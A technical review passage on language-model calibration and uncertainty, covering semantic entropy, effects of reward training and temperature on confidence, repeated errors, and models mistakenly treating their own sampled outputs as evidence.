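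The base models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of the samples gave it. Nakkiran and colleagues call this underconfidence, which is correct if that share is read as the chance that the most common answer is right. But if 60% of the samples give the right answer, a single reply has a 60% chance of being right, so the spread is accurate about single replies.

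### Likely text and true answers

Log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write. If 80% of the texts that discuss a question repeat a popular myth, the model minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.8. That probability is good for predicting the next text, but it would be a bad credence that the myth is true. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, for this kind of reason.

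The base models were probably so well calibrated on trivia because the text that follows a trivia question is usually the right answer. Each prompt in these experiments also began with five worked examples, which would have made it clear that correct answers should follow. In that setting, predicting the text and predicting the truth are nearly the same task. They may be quite different tasks when the question is asked on a forum full of confident amateurs.

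Calibration is also a property of a whole set of questions. A perfectly calibrated model can be wrong on one in a hundred of the questions where its samples agree 99% of the time. A user looking at the spread of answers to that one question could not tell that the model was wrong.

### What training for reward changes

Developers almost always post-train a base model before releasing it as a chatbot. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check of the answer or from a second model that imitates human preferences.

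Take the agent that is 70% sure of A, and suppose it earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This keeps rising until q reaches 1, so reward pushes the policy to give the same answer every time, as greedy decoding does. But reward changes the network itself, so sampling at temperature 1 won't restore the old spread. The agent hasn't learned anything about whether A is true.

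*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in stating that any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single reply unless something in the training encourages variety. If several wordings or lines of reasoning are correct, any mixture of them earns full reward. But reward gives the model no reason to keep the less likely *answer*. Many training methods also penalize a model for moving too far from where it started, which limits the collapse but doesn't make the probabilities match again.

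OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which drew wide attention to the effect, plotted the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions against how often it was right. The two matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that post-training can hurt calibration even while accuracy improves. Reward models may be another cause. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), they often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not those responses are correct.

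In a newer experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first was the base model. The second had also been trained to imitate example answers, which still uses log loss. The third had then been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. They tested only one family of models, but they measured spread directly, by resampling.

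Ma and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B while it trained on mathematics with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On problems from a competition for high-school students, the model's average confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so the model was already very overconfident before this training and became somewhat more so. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several reward schemes and reports that rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models.

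Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B three kinds of additional training on the same data, covering seven sets of questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 |
| After imitating correct answers (log loss) | 82.0% | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 |

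In this table, GRPO and DPO both reduced the calibration error a little, although Xie and colleagues write that they "degraded confidence reliability". The experiment shows that more reward training failed to fix a poorly calibrated model, whereas training with log loss did. It can't show that reward training harms a well-calibrated model, because the released model had already been through reinforcement learning.

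They also did not resample. This hardly matters on the multiple-choice tasks, because the probability of each option is also how often the model would pick it at temperature 1. On the open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". That probability measures the model's credence that its answer is correct, which could differ from the spread of its answers.

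Xie and colleagues let both versions of the model retrieve documents for a trivia question whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions for which the released model retrieved documents rose only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. For the version retrained with log loss, the share rose from under 2% to 84%.

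## Can experiments separate sampling randomness from missing knowledge?

If a model answers "Edinburgh" four times and "Glasgow" once, an outsider can see that its answers vary, but not why. Training may have left the model unsure about Scotland, the temperature may be high, or the question may allow several good answers. Researchers want to tell these causes apart, mainly to catch wrong answers. Most of their experiments measure how much the outputs vary, although the researchers want to know whether an answer is correct.

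### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures the spread of an agent's answers by meaning instead of wording. To compute it, a researcher

1. samples several answers to the same question,
2. puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that, given the question, neither could be true without the other, and
3. takes the entropy of the groups' shares.

A second language model usually judges the entailment. Suppose the five answers are "Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh", "Scotland's capital is Edinburgh", "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "Glasgow". The first four form one group and "Glasgow" forms another, so the semantic entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. If we counted each distinct text as a different answer, the entropy would be log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, the maximum for five answers.

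Five answers give a coarse measurement. A model that outputs "Glasgow" 10% of the time and "Edinburgh" the rest would give five Edinburghs 59% of the time and score zero.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this score to look for "confabulations", their word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning a new seed can change them. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 from older open models such as Llama 2, then checked whether the score predicted errors in a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1.

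They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy computed without grouping by meaning averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698.

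More recent tests show that this average combines two very different cases. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on science questions and found an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46 for errors that the model repeated every time. Farquhar and colleagues had said that their method was not meant for repeated errors.

They also did not try to separate missing knowledge from other reasons for spread. A question with several good answers produces several groups even if the model knows all of them, and so does an agent's choice among several good next actions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that, in tests on Gemma 3 12B, correct answers to such questions got higher uncertainty scores, which made them harder to distinguish from wrong answers. When a question was ambiguous, the model often picked one interpretation and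 stuck to it, so its answers agreed although the question was unclear. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.904 on trivia after combining uncertainty scores with a separate signal of how ambiguous the question is. Knowing why the answers vary therefore seems to help, if the reason can be identified from something other than the spread.

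### Varying one thing at a time

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, tried to find the reason by changing one part of the process and keeping the rest fixed. They computed semantic entropy in three ways for each question:

- For "input ambiguity", another model rewrote the question in five ways without changing its meaning, and the model under test answered each version by greedy decoding.
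- For "knowledge gaps", they trained five slightly different copies of the model, and each copy answered the original question by greedy decoding.
- For "decoding randomness", the original model answered the original question five times at temperature 0.7 with different seeds.

They then measured how well each score predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). The table gives the AUROC.

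| Questions and model | Input score | Knowledge score | Decoding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On trivia, the input and decoding scores each helped predict failure, and they worked better together. Taparia and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA questions into low, middle and high bands on each score. The failure rate was 0.17 for questions low on both scores and 0.83 for questions high on both.

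The mathematics results are strange, because an AUROC of 0.334 means that wrong answers usually had lower uncertainty scores than right ones. Taparia and colleagues suggest that the models made confident mistakes in their reasoning. But when they rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and compared it with the failure rate, the average gap on GSM8K was between 0.81 and 0.93. A gap that large is possible only if nearly all the scores were close to 0 on problems marked wrong or close to 1 on problems marked right. An error in the grading or grouping seems more likely. Judging whether two worked solutions entail each other is much harder than comparing two names, and the paper describes two grading rules, one based on shared words and one on entailment.

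Other evidence suggests that mathematical errors can be detected from a model's probabilities. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked the uncertainty at each token of a single greedy solution. Uncertainty tended to fall more steeply in correct solutions. A classifier trained on such patterns predicted GSM8K errors with an AUROC of 0.783 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.807 for the best of five models. These results aren't quite comparable with Taparia and colleagues' scores, which did not learn from solutions already marked right or wrong, as this classifier did.

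### Why new seeds reveal missing knowledge

The trivia results are puzzling. The score labelled "decoding randomness" predicted which answers were wrong, even though a random seed has nothing to do with trivia, while the score labelled "knowledge gaps" did no better than chance.

Answers vary more on some questions than on others because the policy differs between questions. The seeds are equally random for every question, so they can't explain the difference. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of its answer to one question and 60% sure of its answer to another, with one alternative for each, and that its sampling probabilities at temperature 1 equal its credences. At temperature 0.7, five sampled answers all match about 93% of the time on the first question and 11% of the time on the second. The temperature and the seeds are the same for both questions, so this gap comes from the agent's knowledge.

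Resampling a fixed model can reveal missing knowledge, much as tapping train wheels with a hammer used to reveal cracks. Railway workers tapped every wheel the same way, so a difference in the sound came from the wheels. "Decoding randomness" is therefore a misleading name for what resampling shows.

The name matters because Taparia and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each source: clarifying questions for input, retrieving documents for knowledge, and a new sampling strategy for decoding. A new strategy sometimes helps. When they asked who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons, Gemma 3 27B sometimes said "Ted Cassidy" when sampling, but greedy decoding gave the right answer, John Astin. But if a model splits its probability between two names because it never learned the right one, greedy decoding only makes it repeat the same guess. Greedy decoding also makes errors harder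 to predict, since the decoding score predicted them much less well when Taparia and colleagues computed it from greedy answers.

The input score has a similar problem. It measures how easily rewording a question changes the model's answer, and the answer is likely to change when the model is unsure. The score doesn't directly measure ambiguity, because if a question is ambiguous, a rewording that keeps its meaning should be ambiguous too.

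In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) use the term "epistemic leakage" for cases where a model's missing knowledge distorts a measure of ambiguity. This can happen when a method spells out several meanings of a question and compares the model's answers to each. For example, a model that can name the champion of only one sport might give the same winner for every meaning of "Who won the championship in 2024?", which would make the question look unambiguous. Nahum and colleagues instead list the possible meanings, group the equivalent ones and compute the entropy over the groups, without generating any answers. On three sets of questions, this detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for answer-based methods. The gain is small and the task remains difficult, but the new scores were also less correlated with the model's missing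 knowledge.

### Are the retrained copies too alike?

One can estimate the disagreement term in the entropy decomposition by comparing copies of a model, but only if the copies differ as much as the training data allow.

Taparia and colleagues' copies probably didn't differ enough. All five had the same pretraining, followed by one pass through the same additional questions using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to adjust them. The copies differed mainly in the seed used for that short extra training. If pretraining had taught the base model a false birth year, all five copies would probably repeat it. If the base model gave one year a 60% probability and another 40%, greedy decoding would still produce the same year in every copy unless the extra training changed which year was more likely. A score that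 is the same for nearly every question has an AUROC of about 0.5, and Taparia and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.5 in three of four tests.

So the result shows that five lightly retrained copies are a poor way to measure missing knowledge, which may still be related to errors.

More thorough retraining may not be enough either. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained eight separate image classifiers to predict how human annotators would label blurry or ambiguous pictures. The variance between the classifiers gave an estimated average squared error of 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the actual error rose to 0.148 while the estimate stayed at 0.014. The classifiers had the same gaps in knowledge, so they agreed even where they were wrong.

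### Predicting pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues propose a way to measure missing knowledge without relying on disagreement between copies. They train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question and let it see the first before it predicts the second. They compare this to a student looking at somebody else's exam paper. Looking helps only if the student didn't already know the material, so how much the student's answer changes indicates how much knowledge was missing.

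Suppose a model predicts flips of three coins. The first is fair, and the model knows it. The second lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the model can't tell which. The third could have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. For a single flip, the model should predict heads with probability 0.5 in every case, so one-flip predictions can't show whether it knows a coin's bias.

Now let the model see one flip, which came up heads, before it predicts another flip of the same coin. For the second coin, the chance of two heads is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, and dividing by 0.5 gives a chance of 0.82 that heads follows heads. The estimated variance of the coin's true probability of heads is

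V = p(heads) × [p(heads after seeing heads) − p(heads)]

| Coin | Chance of heads | Chance of heads after seeing heads | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% or 10% heads | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Any bias equally likely | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, which is how far the second coin's true probability is from the model's 0.5. Johnson and colleagues prove that V always equals the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the true ones if the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated.

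The same idea works for sentences. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", with randomly chosen true statements as the answers. Even when the model knows a digit, each statement has a low probability because many others are also true. The researchers therefore divided the probability of a statement by its probability after the model has seen the same statement as a first answer.

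Suppose the model cannot tell which of the ten digits it is shown, and that 30% of the answers about any 7 are "That is 7". It should give "That is 7" a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. After seeing that statement from a reliable source, it should raise the probability to 0.3. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.03/0.3 = 0.1, which is also the chance that the statement is true. If the model could already identify the digit as a 7, both probabilities would be 0.3 and the ratio would be 1.

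In the experiment, false statements were generally slightly rarer than this ratio predicted. Filtering by the ratio also let the model give more answers, with fewer false ones, than filtering by semantic grouping or by the probability of the text. Some ratios exceeded 1, which would be impossible for a perfectly calibrated model, and a few malformed statements had ratios around 10,000.

Like ordinary training on text, this method teaches a model what people say, so it can't detect a myth that everyone who supplied the answers believed. It also needs two independent answers to each training question, which internet text rarely provides. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, later extended the theory from pairs to larger sets of independent labels, but they tested it on image classification, where several labels for one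 picture are easy to collect.

### Showing a model its earlier answers

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a related method in 2024, often called iterative prompting, that needs no special training. The experimenter asks a question, puts the model's answer into a new prompt as one possible answer, and asks again. The suggestion should influence the model if it lacks knowledge, but make little difference if the question has several good answers.

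For example, suppose a model is 50/50 between two birth years for a minor chemist, but gives whichever year the prompt mentions with probability 0.8. The first answer then carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about the second. Now suppose the model names Edinburgh or Glasgow equally often when asked for a Scottish city, even when the prompt mentions one of them. The first answer then carries no information about the second. When the prompt mentions no answer, entropy can't distinguish the two cases, since it is 1 bit in both.

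The weakness is that an ordinary model hasn't learned to treat the suggestion as an independent expert's answer. It might repeat the suggestion because it tends to agree with users or copy text in its prompt.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues ran a similar test in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). They trained a small model on two kinds of artificial questions. Some had an answer that was chosen at random once and then fixed, and the others had a new random answer every time. When the prompt included an answer, the model copied it if the question had a fixed answer, even when the one in the prompt was wrong, but didn't copy it for the other questions. So a language model can learn to copy only when there is a fixed answer to know.

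They then tried the test on real text, giving a model its own guesses for the next token as hints to predict whether a larger model would be sure of that token. For LLaMA 7B, the AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for its entropy without hints. But for the Pythia models it was only 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy alone. The results also depended on putting a special token, which marks the start of a new document, between the hint and the prompt. Without a separator, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B fell from 0.68 to 0.56. Whether a model copies a hint thus depends on the model and the formatting as well as on missing knowledge.

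Nahum and colleagues still list iterative prompting among the current ways to split a model's uncertainty without access to its weights. Other researchers have moved to methods that use the network's internals.

### Using a larger model as the answer key

In the main experiment of the same paper, Ahdritz and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. The phrase "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is unsure how to continue it lacks knowledge. The phrase "Vänern is" has many good continuations. To label such cases automatically, they ran a larger model on the same text. If the small model was unsure of the next token but the large one was nearly certain, they labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If both were unsure, they treated it as roughly aleatoric.

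A probe trained on LLaMA 7B's activations predicted whether LLaMA 30B would be certain about the next token, with an AUROC of 0.94 on Wikipedia articles. The best cutoff on the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54, because the test used only tokens for which that entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia, but it also worked on computer code (0.82) and on posts from question-and-answer sites (0.88). The small model's activations therefore reveal more about the kind of uncertainty than its output probabilities alone do.

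These scores come from an easier version of the task that excluded tokens where the large model had only moderate confidence. With those tokens included, accuracy for the LLaMA 7B and 65B pair fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The labels are also imperfect. They count a fact that neither model has learned as aleatoric, and if the large model predicts something false with high confidence, they train the probe to treat the matter as knowable without marking the prediction as wrong.

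Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, replace the larger model with a hypothetical one, the same network given the best possible prompt. They define epistemic uncertainty as the gap between that ideal model and the actual one. Nobody can compute this gap, so they approximate it for questions about a supplied document, using activation patterns that indicate whether the model is relying on the document, understanding it and answering honestly. The method needs a few labelled examples but no resampling. It beat the best existing methods by up to 13 points on a measure of how well a score identifies answers to reject. It probably suits documents better than trivia, since no single prompt could supply every fact the network lacks.

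### How temperature changes the scores

Researchers who measure spread have to choose a temperature. Very low temperatures remove the spread and very high ones make every token about equally likely, so a useful temperature must be somewhere in between.

The table shows how often five samples would all agree for an agent that is 90% sure of its answer and for one that is 70% sure, if each has only one alternative answer.

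| Temperature | 90% sure | 70% sure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

With unlimited samples, any temperature above zero would rank these agents correctly. With only five, a low temperature makes both look certain, and a high one makes both look unsure. The best temperature also depends on which levels of certainty the researcher needs to tell apart.

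Low temperatures can make uncertainty harder to detect. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) found that sampling-based methods had more trouble estimating uncertainty when the temperature was lowered to 0.5. *HACK* (2025) reports that more of the false answers from Mistral models looked certain at 0.5 than at 1. But there is no agreed best temperature. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tests whether solutions are more often right when the entropy of the answer falls at every step of the reasoning. The difference in accuracy was 23.1 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. With 300 problems at each setting, this uneven pattern could easily be noise. Farquhar and colleagues found that their results were not very sensitive to the details of sampling.

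Scores based on token probabilities can also mislead. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) reports that software such as vLLM and OpenAI's API typically returns probabilities for temperature 1, even when it samples at another temperature. A researcher who samples at 0.3 could therefore measure low entropy by counting answers but much higher entropy from the reported probabilities, even though both come from the same run.

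### Errors that leave no spread

A model that gives the same answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, whether that answer is right or wrong. Tan and colleagues call the repeated wrong answers self-consistent errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 had the same meaning as it.

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on errors selected this way. Its AUROC of 0.46 is below chance because some right answers varied slightly and so got higher uncertainty scores than the repeated errors. The other methods are more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the probability of the answer's text scored 0.63 on repeated errors and 0.82 on varying ones, while a probe of the model's activations scored 0.79 and 0.92. So a model's internal state contains some information about errors that the spread of its answers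 does not. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) similarly notes that token probabilities can be low even when every sample gives the same answer.

An error's category depends partly on the temperature. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in one answer and 0.1 in another would give fifteen matching answers 83% of the time at temperature 0.5, but only 21% of the time at temperature 1. Some of Tan and colleagues' repeated errors might therefore have shown a spread at a higher temperature, though an error with a credence of 0.999 would not.

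Larger models don't seem to make fewer repeated errors. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, varying errors became much rarer as models grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes.

Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Each model answered every problem eight times in each condition at temperature 0.6, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. On a set of mathematics problems, reasoning raised this chance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49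 for the 32-billion one. The chance rose in all ten comparisons. When Althoubi looked only at problems that a model got wrong at least twice in both conditions, nine comparisons had enough data, and it rose in all nine.

Reasoning also made the models right more often, so there were fewer errors to detect. But in the smaller model, the probability of the answer's text, a common warning sign of error, stopped working. A high probability predicted a right answer when the model didn't reason and a wrong answer when it did.

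A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, combining this probe with the original one raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

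## Should an agent treat its own sampled output as evidence?

If the agent that is 70% sure of A samples one answer at temperature 1 and gets A, it should still be 70% sure. The answer came from what the agent already knew plus a random number, and neither is new evidence about the world.

A language model can easily mistake its own output for evidence, because that output becomes part of the text it is continuing. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". If a person had written that name, it would be evidence that Maxwell was the author. Because the model learned from text written by people, it may treat its own guess as evidence too and go on to describe Maxwell's other work.

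### Why a draw carries no information

In the notation from the first section, W is the state of the world, D is what the agent knows, U is the seed, and the output is Y = f(D, U). Let I(W; U | D) be the average number of bits that U would add about W for an agent that already has D. The result takes two lines:

1. The seed is independent of the world and the agent's information taken together, so P(W | D, U) = P(W | D), which means that I(W; U | D) = 0.
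2. Once D is fixed, Y depends only on U, so it can't carry more information about W than U does, and I(W; Y | D) = 0 as well.

The proof needs four assumptions. First, the seed must be independent of the question, which it would not be if the software took its seed from the clock and somebody asked for the time. Second, nothing else, such as a web search halfway through, may influence the output. Third, the output must not cause what the question is about, as it would if the agent's order decided what the kitchen cooked. Fourth, the agent's credence must already reflect everything that D implies, which it often does not in practice.

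If the agent forgets where its answer came from, it might treat the answer as testimony from an independent source that is right 70% of the time. Bayes' rule would then raise its credence in A from 0.70 to 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. Two more draws of A would raise its credence to 0.93 and then 0.97, though the agent has learned nothing about the question.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyze this mistake exactly in a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns the game by watching the expert. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, and let a be the number of the box that the expert or the model opens.

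Now the model has to play by itself, without knowing θ. It predicts that the expert would open box 1 with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, so it picks a box at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on this pick as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | a=1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to winning, although its true chance is one half. It would have assigned the same probability if it had picked box 2.

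The error is in the factor P(a | θ), which describes someone who could see where the prize was. When the model picks, its probability of choosing box 1 is some number Q that is the same wherever the prize is. Treating the pick as an intervention, written do(a), means putting Q in place of that factor:

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = (Q × 1/2) / (Q × 1/2 + Q × 1/2) = 1/2

When the box opens, the model does learn something. Let o be what it finds. The two ways of updating are then

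P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. The second formula is the correct one, and it differs only in leaving out what the pick would have revealed if an expert had made it.

| After picking box 1 | Conditioning on the pick | Treating it as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
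| Probability that it is in box 2, once a frog jumps out | undefined (0/0) | 1 |

The undefined entry arises because the model had ruled out a frog altogether, so Bayes' rule has nothing to work with when one appears.

### Learning from outcomes

Most experts make some mistakes and most outcomes involve some luck, so Ortega and colleagues also tried a bandit problem with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that has learned these numbers, but not which machine is best, happens to pick machine 3. Its credence that machine 3 is best should change as follows.

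| Stage | Conditioning on the pick | Treating it as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pick | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the pick, before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After a win | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| After a loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |

If the model conditions on its pick of machine 3, it rates that machine higher than it did at the start, even after a loss. In one simulated run, a model that updated this way played machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns, won five times, and never tried machine 1, which was the best. The model settled on the best machine in only one of the three runs with conditioning. In all three runs where it treated its picks as interventions, it was mostly playing machine 1 by the end.

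Treating sampled outputs as interventions also leads to Thompson sampling. When the model samples from its prediction of what the expert would do, it in effect draws a hypothesis θ from its credences and acts on it, and only the results change those credences. A model that conditions on its own outputs also draws hypotheses, but each draw makes it more likely to draw the same hypothesis again.

The two formulas give the same answer if the model observes θ before it acts, and nearly the same answer if it gets plenty of informative evidence from outside. For example, a model with the paper's title page in its prompt is unlikely to develop delusions about Maxwell.

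### Teaching a model which rule to use

A neural network has no switch between conditioning and intervening. It learns whichever habit lowers its loss in training, so Ortega and colleagues propose two training signals. For events outside the agent they use "factual teaching", which is ordinary prediction: the agent predicts the next observation and pays a log loss based on what really happened. For actions they use "counterfactual teaching":

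1. The agent predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction.
2. The agent's action, not the expert's, goes into the history, and the game continues from there.
3. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done, and the agent pays a log loss based on the probability it gave to that action.

In the prize-or-frog game, the agent would find a frog half the time if it picked at random, so it would learn to expect a prize with probability 1/2 after its own picks.

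This requires an expert who is available throughout training. Recordings aren't enough, because they can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently from the expert. Switching to another recording that begins with the agent's action doesn't help, because it may come from a game with the prize in the other box. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open.

Chatbots also have to interpret the same word differently depending on who wrote it. If a user writes "Glasgow", that is evidence of what the user thinks, but the model gains no new evidence by writing the word itself. A model would have to learn this distinction, and in principle it could, because chat software marks who wrote each turn.

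### Errors that later text defends

Google DeepMind's *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities, sampling at temperature 1. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". In the version where the second prompt contained no new information, the model's confidence in its first answer was on average only 0.001 higher than an ideal Bayesian's when that answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 0.210 too high, and it never changed its answer.

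The model wasn't simply copying the visible answer. On a trivial task (which of two numbers is even), the researchers showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own, and it switched answers 74.5% of the time. The effect also disappeared when they said that the visible answer came from another model. Another model's answer should have more influence than the model's own, since the other model might have information that this one lacks.

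Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 open models without special training in reasoning reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models had the knowledge they needed to correct it.

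But a model may stop after a wrong answer because it has learned that replies end there, not because it has become surer of the answer. Words that signal a correction were rare in the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined. The 64.5% figure also applies only to planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

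Models may also invent support for a wrong answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that GPT-4 said 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, although in a separate conversation it said that 13 was not a factor. Over 1,500 yes-or-no questions of this sort, GPT-4 was right only 16.6% of the time. In fresh conversations, it rejected 87% of the false claims it had used to defend its wrong answers. (The right reply to nearly all of these follow-up questions was "no", so a model with a leaning toward "no" would also do well.)

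These answers came from greedy decoding, and temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 made little difference, so the random draw is not the cause. A greedy answer depends on D alone, so it is no better as evidence than a sampled one, and either can mislead a model.

A model can also draw false conclusions about itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up a number on each turn and add it to a running total. They then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct. It would be sensible to expect more errors from a stranger who had written a hundred turns of bad arithmetic, but a model that expects errors from itself,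 and acts on that prediction, will produce them.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that false claims in long factual answers tend to follow one another. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter version. Part of this may be because a model that knows little about someone's childhood will probably make several errors in that paragraph, whether or not the first causes the second. Chakrabarti also found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another than on the first in a run. Measures of spread may therefore detect a guess more easily than the claims the model builds on it.

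One can test for this kind of mistake without knowing the right answers. A rational agent's possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to its present credence. This is called the martingale property. The agent that treated its own answer as testimony violates it. Its credence in A rises to 0.84 if it draws A, which has probability 0.7, and falls to 0.50 if it draws B, which has probability 0.3. The average is about 0.74, but its present credence is 0.70.

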